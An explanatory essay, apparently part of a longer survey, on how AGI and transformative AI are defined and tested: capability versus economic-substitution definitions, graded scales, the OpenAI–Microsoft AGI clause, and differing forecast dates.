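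Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because the model could not yet do some useful cognitive tasks, such as running a profitable vending machine. There was no agreed test that could settle the disagreement.

A definition limited to remote work doesn't require robots. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work that people can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reserves "AGI" in its survey of AGI definitions for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert standard, including complicated projects that take months.

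Cotra used a remote worker as a reference point in a forecast for Open Philanthropy. AISafety.info, an introductory reference site, describes this example as a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra described a "virtual human" that could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. An employer could test a system against this standard by giving it the same assignments, deadlines and budget as a new employee.

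Cotra, however, defined TAI by an outcome, a tenfold increase in growth, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. The virtual human was only an example of a system capable enough to cause this. A somewhat less capable system might also do it if it were superhuman at some things, despite gaps elsewhere. Her forecast was therefore about a "transformative model", one that would double the economy within a couple of years if someone introduced it into the world of the day. An employer can test whether a system does remote work well, but the claim that it would then double the economy is a prediction.

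### One decisive activity

Karnofsky's criterion about AI that could do the work of scientists was an early definition based on a single activity. He later named the idea PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for forecasting AI progress, has a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder, which is AI that can replace all the coders at a company trying to build AGI. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments and makes all the company's human researchers obsolete.

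In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project counts its coding milestone, the Automated Coder, as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Only the company's managers could reliably say whether this is true, and they might have reasons not to. The condition is also easier to meet than replacing the entire staff. Suppose a company produces 100 units of working code a month with engineers and AI together, 40 with AI alone and 20 with engineers alone. Its managers would rather lose the engineers, so the AI meets the condition, but losing them would still reduce output by 60 percent.

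Cotra's test for full automation of AI research limits that loss. She imagines the leading company firing all its technical staff. If its technical progress slows by less than 25 percent, AI has fully automated the research. She calls the figure arbitrary. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, she places this threshold on a longer scale. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when it can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as it would in chess.

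Agriculture has not reached even adequacy, because without people the tractors would stand idle and nothing would be harvested. The company in the example has passed parity in coding but is far from supremacy. Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

### How a capability test works

Turning any of these definitions into a test takes the same steps. An examiner chooses a set of tasks, a way of sampling from it, and a group of people to compare the system with. She decides what counts as success and how often the system must succeed. She also limits the resources and help the system may use. Then she runs the system and compares the results. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls choices like these "hidden parameters" and argues that they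 largely determine the verdict.

Suppose an examiner draws several hundred projects from a website for freelancers. Typical freelancers deliver acceptable work on 70 percent of them. Specialists do so on 90 percent and charge $300 a project. An AI system succeeds on 75 percent and costs $40 an attempt. The table shows whether the system passes different versions of the test.

| Version of the test | AI system | Standard | Verdict |
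|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, against typical freelancers | 75% | 70% | Pass |
| All projects, against specialists | 75% | 90% | Fail |
| Only projects that take over a week, against typical freelancers | 40% | 60% | Fail |
| All projects, with a fixed success rate | 75% | 95% | Fail |
| Against specialists, with ten attempts and a person to pick the best | 92% | 90% | Pass |
| The same, at no more than a specialist's fee | 92% for $400 | 90% for $300 | Fail |

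Every row describes the same system, yet a company could truthfully announce that it had beaten the specialists and a critic could truthfully deny it. The figures are also favorable to AI. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI was still failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects.

A fixed success rate can exclude people as well as machines, since even the specialists in the example fall short of 95 percent. Some definitions of AGI deliberately exclude people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence.

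Whether a test should allow outside help can depend on whether it is meant to measure cognition or work. Many AI systems make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a long record of earlier work, or for unreliable recall by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they hide the missing ability. An employer might not care as long as the work gets done, just as she would let an accountant keep notes.

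### Systems that nobody has deployed

An examiner can run a capability test before a developer releases a system, which avoids the delay of an outcome definition. This matters most for systems that might never reach customers. An Automated Coder would do its most consequential work inside the company that built it, where it might greatly speed up AI research while the company's sales barely changed. A laboratory could also have the equivalent of millions of workers before it sold anything. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's description of "powerful AI", in which the computers used to train a model can then run all the copies that make up Amodei's "country of geniuses".

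Dangerous capabilities may also not appear in economic data. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. They note that strategically important AI can arrive before or after AGI. Evaluators can test for parts of these abilities under controlled conditions, whereas a definition based on outcomes would apply only after an attack had happened.

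In online discussions of AI forecasts, some people have extended this argument to the definition of TAI. They define TAI as AI that could radically change economic growth, whether or not anyone deploys it for that purpose. For instance, AI systems might fight a war that collapses growth and destroys most of the economy but leaves a few protected data centres and factories, whose controllers then decide the future. Or governments might use AI mainly as an adviser and keep it out of the rest of the economy, in which case growth might hardly change. On this view, the point after which nobody can reverse the result matters more. A reader of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) similarly proposed forecasting that point of no return instead of TAI.

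These cases are good evidence that the definition of TAI should not require rapid growth. But "capable of" is hard to turn into a definition, because whether a system could transform the economy depends on how many copies its owners can run, how many robots and power stations are available, and whether governments permit its use. A fairly modest system might count as capable of transforming the economy eventually if we assume no limits on these, while even a very advanced one might not if we assume strict limits.

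An examiner can't resolve this by experiment because she can't test the system on a whole economy. She has to test it on smaller tasks and use a theory to predict its effect on growth from the results. That theory has to include how readily capital can replace labour, so a capability definition of TAI partly depends on the same economics as the substitution definition. A definition of AGI can avoid this because it includes no claim about the economy. The point of no return also depends on who controls the system and what their rivals can do, so it isn't a capability of the system.

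### Uneven skills and outdated tests

Critics of capability definitions object that there is no single human level to match. Keep the Future Human points out that people differ greatly in their ability at any kind of cognitive work, and that intelligence has many dimensions, so AI is bound to be far ahead of people on some and well behind on others. AI will therefore be late to pass a test that requires human performance at everything, if it passes at all. A system that could design weapons might still not count as AGI because it could not remember the plot of a film. AISafety.info expects that by the time AI passes such a test, it will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks.

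Adding up marks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, creates the opposite problem, because strengths can make up for crippling weaknesses. They give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage, and so has a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models' scores under different ways of combining the abilities, which vary with an exponent p. The standard formula for such averages is:

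score = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is the fraction of the marks the system earned for one ability. This is the production function from the previous section, with abilities in place of capital and labour, and p in place of ρ. At p = 1 the abilities are perfect substitutes, and GPT-5 scores 57 percent, the ordinary average. At p = 0.5 it scores 49 percent. As p approaches zero, the score falls to zero, because the model earned no marks for memory storage. If it gained one point there, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 58 percent, but its score at p = 0 would rise from zero to 49 percent.

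Neither extreme seems right. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which suggests a lower p than that of the ordinary average they use. They acknowledge that the total score can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it. Definitions based on one decisive activity largely avoid this problem, since an Automated Coder does not need to understand music.

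Tests also become outdated. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, so although that part of the test can still help decide whether a system matches an educated adult, it can't distinguish GPT-5 from a system that solves problems no mathematician can. A high score can also come from training on the test questions or on very similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to rephrase questions or write new ones, and to treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient evidence of an ability. This keeps the definition usable when a test fails, but it leaves more to the examiner's judgment, so two examiners may give the same system different scores.

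### Moving standards and economic conditions

People often raise the standard for AGI once machines have met it, as Hendrycks and colleagues complain, but they also lower it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra recalled a panel whose members expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, but also to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she asked about the apparent tension, they retreated to saying that "we kind of already have AGI". She now tries to avoid the term, which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down".

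Companies have a financial reason to adjust the standard in whichever direction suits them. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition decides when a company can claim to have reached AGI, which can raise its valuation or trigger regulation. The paper applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the results show that different definitions can lead to different conclusions, but not how often they do.

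OpenAI's emphasis has changed since it wrote its charter. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the company's new principles as less concerned with AGI. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about changes to its operating principles, but that promise would not stop it from changing its test. A better safeguard would be for an independent body to publish the task set, comparison group and limits in advance, and to report the result of the old test even after someone proposes a new one. Some changes would still be justified, because a test can turn out to measure the wrong thing.

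The standard set by the phrase "economically valuable work" changes even if the wording stays the same, because the value of work depends on how scarce it is. If AI translates documents for almost nothing, translation loses most of its market value, and tasks that AI cannot do become a larger share of valuable work. Unless the definition fixes the list of work at a certain date, as Karnofsky's did, a system could take over more work every year without ever outperforming people at "most" of the work that is valuable at the time.

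Cost conditions also bring economics into the test. Cotra's virtual human has to be about as cheap as a human worker, so the same program could qualify in Zurich and fail in Dhaka, where wages are lower. Under the later wording of the Automated Coder definition, whether a system qualifies depends on which input a company would rather give up. These conditions make it harder to test the system in isolation, but they make a pass much better evidence that the system could replace people. Hendrycks and colleagues leave cost out, so their score can't provide such evidence.

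Cotra's most recent alternative to AGI depends on deployment as well as ability. In Planned Obsolescence, she proposes looking for a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is close to the economy in which machines build machines without human help. AI might have all the necessary skills and still fail this test if people had kept the job of building power plants for themselves. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage, since she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own production as soon as they can. But nobody could run the test directly, and she expects a period in which AI does most of the work and it is unclear whether the few people still involved are replaceable.

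## Sharp lines and graded scales

A sharp definition sorts every case into yes or no, which makes it awkward to apply during the period of uncertainty that Cotra expects. A graded definition gives a level or a quantity instead, so it can show that an economy depends on people somewhat less than it did a year ago.

Either kind can rest on economics or on capability:

| | Sharp | Graded |
|---|---|---|
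| **Economic** | AI is transformative once capital is a gross substitute for labour (σ above 1) | AI is more transformative the higher it pushes σ |
| **Capability** | AGI is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | A system has a level, from "emerging" to "superhuman" (Google DeepMind) |

Moving from the right column to the left only requires deciding where on the scale to draw a line, while moving from the top row to the bottom requires measuring something else. Someone who likes the substitution definition because it concerns dependence on workers therefore doesn't have to accept a threshold at σ = 1, since crossing it may change almost nothing.

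Whether a definition uses a sharp line or a graded scale is also no guide to the pace of events. The age of majority, for example, is a sharp line drawn across the gradual process of growing up, and a seismograph gives a graded reading of a sudden earthquake.

### Levels of social change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* bases its scale on three properties of the change that AI could bring about. Every level requires the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. The change can also vary in breadth, which is how many aspects of life it affects, and in extremity (or depth), which is its size relative to the period.

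| Level | What the AI could change irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, but so extremely that measures of human progress shift radically, or that trends once thought irreversible go into reverse | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

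Only the top level is as demanding as Karnofsky's rough definition of TAI. To show how much the levels differ, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years. Both curves turn sharply upwards with the industrial revolution, even on a logarithmic scale, and no single later technology affected them as broadly.

The scale combines breadth and extremity into a single ranking, which works as long as they rise together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say they focus on such cases for practical reasons. But suppose AI weapons let one state defeat all the others. The change would be extreme and probably irreversible, yet if it stayed mainly within warfare, it would rank at the lowest level, alongside a lasting change in education. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede part of this when they write that AI surveillance could have much wider effects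 than its place on the scale suggests if it made authoritarian rule robust. Scoring breadth and extremity separately would solve the problem, but then some cases could not be ranked against each other.

A graded definition can record gradual change if it happens, but society does not have to pass through the levels one at a time. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading, at least directly, to any broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that AI might have radical effects without smaller ones beforehand to serve as a warning.

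### Levels of performance

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, separate performance from generality. Performance is the "depth" of a system's capabilities, or how it compares with people at a given task. Generality is their "breadth", the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the design to the industry standard for self-driving cars, which also uses numbered levels.

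METR's *AGI*, a survey of definitions, summarises the scheme's "emerging" level as matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the higher levels. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A narrow system can still rank high. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a virtuoso narrow AI, whereas the general chatbots of 2024 were only emerging AGI. Autonomy has its own scale, as Aguilera Briones notes, so a system's performance level doesn't depend on how much supervision its users give it.

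The word "most" still hides a sharp line. Suppose that a system beats 90 percent of skilled adults on 45 percent of tasks, beats between 50 and 90 percent of them on another 30 percent, and does worse than the typical skilled adult on the rest. It reaches the competent standard on 75 percent of tasks. The system is competent if "most" means more than half, but only emerging if it means four-fifths. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as binary, since it classes a system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they instead propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

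Placing a system on the scale is harder than describing the scale. Aguilera Briones finds that the step from percentiles to levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels and proposes a taxonomy of human cognition to test against, says that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such comparisons, a claim that a system has reached the 90th percentile is largely guesswork.

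Dividing a scale into levels also creates more boundaries to argue about. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each of its levels. One condition for "self-improving AI" is that a system keep improving for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, so a system that stops improving after six days remains one level lower. Most such boundaries will matter less than a single line marked "AGI", unless someone ties a law or a payment to one of them.

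### The share of tasks

A graded scale, such as a percentage, can be used to measure how fast AI advances. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, models how fast that might happen. It tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Davidson defines takeoff as the time it takes to go from 20 percent to 100 percent, and his central estimate was about three years. A definition with a single threshold could not have produced that estimate by itself, because it marks only one date and measuring a duration requires two.

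This is a capability measure with economic weights, and the fixed date matters as much as it did for Karnofsky's list of tasks. Suppose AI can do tasks that made up 40 percent of the value of cognitive work in 2020, and it makes those tasks 90 percent cheaper. If people buy the same amount of everything, the value of the automated tasks falls from 40 to 4 while the rest stays at 60. At the new prices, AI's share is 4/64, or about 6 percent. The 2020 weights keep it at 40 percent, which better reflects what the systems can do. After a few decades of rapid change, though, those weights would no longer match the economy.

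Labour's share of income depends on both the percentage and how essential the remaining tasks are to production, so it can change abruptly even when the percentage rises steadily.

### Why people want a line

Many decisions have only two possible outcomes. A company releases a model or holds it back, a court awards money or refuses to, and a forecaster who bet on 2030 must eventually win or lose.

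A sharp line also lets people act at the same time. If each government decides privately how much automation is too much, each may wait for the others to move first. An agreed threshold gives them all the same signal. A company that has published its threshold in advance will also find it harder to argue, once it has a profitable model ready to sell, that it had promised something weaker.

Graded scales and sharp lines can be combined. OpenAI's safety framework grades dangerous capabilities and attaches precautions to particular grades. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI says Astra is its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that the company has restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. A scale without a threshold would have recorded stronger hacking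 skills but would not have committed OpenAI to respond.

The drawback of a trigger is that a great deal can depend on a tiny difference. Suppose one company pays another $1 billion a year until AI can do 80 percent of a list of tasks. A disagreement over whether the score is 79 or 80 is then worth $1 billion a year, and both sides will hire experts to argue it. If the annual payment instead fell by $10 million with every point, the same disagreement would be worth $10 million a year. A graded scale like this isn't possible when a decision has only two options, such as whether to release a model.

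### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The largest contract known to have used AGI as a trigger was between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. For years, the contract included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was much too vague to determine when AGI had arrived.

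In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a firmer test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

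The profit test is a poor definition of AGI. A mediocre product with no competitors might earn $100 billion, while three companies with equally superhuman systems might undercut each other until none earned much. Someone would also have had to forecast the profits rather than read them from the accounts, because the reported test concerns the *ability* to generate them. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because it meant Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had technology that could generate enough profit to pay the early investors in full.

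OpenAI (2025) announced a different procedure on 28 October, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would make the declaration and its payments to Microsoft would stop at AGI. But the companies published neither the panel's criteria nor its members, as The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. The same article notes that in March 2025, OpenAI had described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". OpenAI thus held a graded view of AGI but signed a contract that treated it as a sharp line. The two are compatible, because a contract may need a trigger even where the technology has no natural break, but OpenAI's view gave the panel little reason to pick one point in the series over another.

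The revision also left less depending on the verdict, and a further revision in April 2026 removed most of what remained:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No new term announced |
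| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the clause is no longer in effect. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported that reading in September, when he said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to techtrenches.dev's *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

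The companies still use sharp lines. A calendar date and a dollar cap are as sharp as any definition of AGI, but the parties can hardly disagree about whether the year 2031 has begun.

Brockman made his remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, where he also said "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He told reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, though Business Standard notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. Techtrenches.dev points out that they also omit results from GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

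Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the claim to the panel and put OpenAI's payments at stake. In September 2026, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without contractual consequences. This suggests that a sharp definition restrains a company only when something depends on whether the definition is met and someone else decides whether it is. It doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the contract so that it could make such a statement, and the new terms gave both companies other things they wanted, including more cloud providers for OpenAI.

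### Forecasts for 2028, 2032 and 2050

The threshold forecasters use can move their published dates by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In late July, the medians on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

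The three dates refer to different events:

| Question | What AI has to do | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human), a test of common-sense language understanding and a school mathematics exam, and explore all of an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, a broad exam of academic knowledge and a programming test, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions | 2032 |
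| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, with most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | 2050 |

Both Metaculus questions require one unified system to pass every test on the list, but the first list is modest. GPT-4 already scored far above the required mark in school mathematics in 2023. The Turing test in that question follows the rules of the Loebner Prize, a competition that has since closed, so the median of 2028 may partly reflect forecasters' guesses about when someone will run the remaining tests. Precise criteria make a question easy to settle, but they can tie its answer to events that no longer matter much.

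The institute's standard is far more demanding because of the word "every". If AI surpasses top professionals in 99 out of 100 occupations, the standard isn't met until AI surpasses them in the last one too. The 2032 question is harder in another respect, since only it requires a machine to handle physical objects. Neither event implies the other, so a consistent forecaster could expect either one first.

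In principle, differences in definition could account for the entire gap between the published dates. A forecaster might expect AI to outperform top professionals in 60 percent of non-physical occupations by 2028, in 90 percent by 2032 and in all of them by 2050. She would then give any of the three published dates, depending on the threshold in the definition, without changing her mind.

The real forecasters are different people, however. On Metaculus, where the two crowds probably overlap a good deal, moving from the weaker definition to the stronger one triples the wait, from about two years to about six. That is at the top of the range in Cotra's warning that a change of definition can double or triple a short forecast. Applying her rule again to the step from the 2032 question to the institute's stricter standard would give a date between late 2038 and early 2045. Definitions would then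 account for roughly a third to 70 percent of the remaining gap of about 18 years, and differences between the forecasters for the rest. Cotra's rule is only approximate, so the true fraction could easily lie outside that range.

The disagreement is larger than it looks, because the institute's figure is conditional and the Metaculus medians are not. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who held that view and a conditional median of 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050.

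Separating the two effects would require a survey asking the same people about all three sets of criteria. Respondents could also estimate a quantity, such as the share of occupations in which AI will outperform top professionals in 2030, 2035 and 2040. Two forecasters whose AGI dates are 18 years apart might agree on when AI will reach that level in most occupations and disagree only about the last few.

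## From being able to do the work to replacing the worker

AI could outperform professionals in an occupation years before firms stop employing people in it. For the same technology, the substitution definition can therefore give a much later date than a capability definition, because substitution also depends on what the AI costs, what the law allows and how easily firms can fit it into their work.

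*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) distinguishes the share of tasks that AI could do from the share that firms have handed over to it, and treats the first as a ceiling towards which the second rises. If the ceiling jumps overnight from zero to 80 percent and firms close a quarter of the remaining gap each year, AI does 20 percent of tasks after one year, 46 percent after three and 75 percent after ten. If firms close three-quarters of the gap each year, it does 60 percent after one year and 79 percent after three. The same leap in capability can therefore lead to slow or fast replacement, and much of the disagreement is about which to expect.

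### The price of a machine worker

Suppose that engineers know how to build a machine that can do any job a person can do. Trammell and Korinek show that firms might still have no reason to build one. In their model, firms can use capital either as equipment for people to work with or as machine workers that take people's place:

Y = A(zK)^α (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here A is the general level of productivity, and z is the fraction of the capital stock that firms use as equipment. One unit of capital provides θ machine workers, so each machine worker requires 1/θ units of capital. As long as people do all the work, α is capital's share of income. Machine workers add to L, which makes them perfect substitutes for people.

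At first all capital is equipment (z = 1). One more unit of equipment then adds αY/K to output, while one more worker, human or machine, adds (1 − α)Y/L. Building a machine worker means giving up 1/θ units of equipment, so it pays once

(1 − α)Y/L > (1/θ) × αY/K

or, after rearranging,

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

If α is 1/3, the last fraction is 1/2. In an economy with $300,000 of capital per worker, machine workers are worth buying if they cost less than $600,000 each. With $450,000 of capital per worker, that threshold rises to $900,000.

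A machine worker can be worth building in a richer economy but not in a poorer one, because wages are higher in the richer economy. Suppose capital returns 10 percent a year in both. In the poorer economy, each worker uses $300,000 of equipment, which earns $30,000 a year. Labour's share of income is twice capital's, so the worker earns $60,000. A machine worker costing $750,000 would save a firm that $60,000 a year, but $750,000 of equipment would earn it $75,000. In the richer economy the wage is $90,000, so the machine would save more than the equipment would earn.

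The same machine can fail the substitution test in a poor economy and pass it in a rich one, whereas a capability definition would count it as transformative in both. In this model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1 until machine workers become profitable, after which the two are perfect substitutes at the margin. The elasticity therefore depends on the economy's wealth as well as on the technology.

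Trammell and Korinek conclude that capability eventually leads to replacement. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will in time make them profitable. But this may take a long time. If machine workers cost $2.4 million each and the break-even price is $600,000, capital per worker has to quadruple, which takes 70 years at 2 percent growth a year. Forecasts of replacement within a decade or two depend on machine workers becoming much cheaper.

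Once firms start building machine workers, general technical progress raises wages but cheaper machine workers push them down. With α at 1/3 and general productivity growing by 1 percent a year, wages fall if the number of machine workers that a unit of capital provides grows by more than 3 percent a year. Computing has improved far faster. Korinek (2024) notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that microprocessor efficiency has doubled about every two years for more than half a century.

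### Obstacles other than the purchase price

An AI system that works only on a computer needs no robot body, but it still costs money to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated this cost as a separate condition in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in Open Philanthropy's forecasting contest. The contest's definition of AGI included a cost limit. They gave a 60 percent chance that someone would invent the necessary algorithms by 2043, and a 40 percent chance that such systems would then learn faster than people. Given both, they estimated a 16 percent chance that running the AI would cost less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. They also set separate conditions for cheap, capable robots (60 percent), enough chips and electricity (46 percent) and no derailment by regulation (70 percent).

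Multiplying their ten probabilities gives 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, and they based the cost estimate on a very uncertain comparison with the human brain. Their list still shows how far apart the definitions can be. Someone who was certain of the algorithms and the fast learning but accepted all their other figures would put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at less than 2 percent.

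Reliability often determines whether a system assists a worker or replaces her. Suppose an AI agent handles an insurance claim in 20 steps and gets each step right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes only 67 percent of claims without a mistake. A clerk then has to check every claim, and if checking takes half as long as doing the work, the insurer still needs half its clerks even if the AI is free. If the agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, 98 percent of claims come out right, and the insurer might check only a sample. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, with several co-authors, have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

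Physical work needs robots as well as intelligence. Korinek assumes that robots capable of any human job would follow soon after AGI, perhaps because AGI would design them, but he expects them to arrive more than five years after 2024. He also lists eight reasons why people might keep working after AGI arrives, half of which he considers temporary. Making and installing the machines takes time, and so does learning the unwritten knowledge that many jobs require. Customers may not trust machines at first. The law also requires judges, legislators and company officers to be human, and many medical and legal services require a licensed professional.

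Some of these protections may preserve the job but little of the work. Korinek expects doctors, lawyers and financial advisers to become a "human veneer" who pass on an AI's advice, knowing that their own judgment would often make it worse. Employment figures would then show no replacement, even though clients no longer depended on the professional's skill. A legislature could end the arrangement by changing the licensing rules, so this demand for labour is much less secure than demand based on ability.

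Korinek expects the other four reasons to last longer. People may want a human therapist or childminder because they value an authentic connection, and they watch sport and ballet partly because the performers are human. Religious services may require a person, and someone has to judge whether AI systems follow human values. Better machines cannot fully remove a preference for human services, because customers are paying for a person to provide them. But such work need not employ many people. Trammell and Korinek point out that horses and sailboats do a much smaller share of tasks than they once did, yet total spending on them has not approached zero. Human services could similarly survive as a small part of a much larger economy.

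### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that passing a capability threshold will not have sudden effects. They argue that if a company announced that it had built AGI, by any definition, nobody would need to act on the news. A technology's effects depend on how it spreads, and many other things would still have to change before a general-purpose system altered the economy.

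Narayanan's talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the product early, and people and organisations later adapt to what it makes possible. A sudden advance in capability may still lead to gradual adaptation. Tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

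The history of computing supports this view. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that large investments in information technology between the 1970s and 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, developed new skills and let more people make decisions.

The main reply is that an AI agent able to do a whole job needs less of this reorganisation. A firm that buys a better tool has to work out who should use it and for what, whereas an agent could take over an employee's inbox, assignments and deadlines and leave the rest of the firm much as it was. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, give further reasons to expect faster change (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared). Older kinds of automation required someone to write down the rules for a task, which excluded work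 that relied on experience and intuition. AI can learn such work from data, and what one system has learned can be copied to others. New firms could organise themselves around AI from the start, and might compete with established firms before those firms have changed. Agents might even build up the organisational knowledge that usually takes a firm many years to develop.

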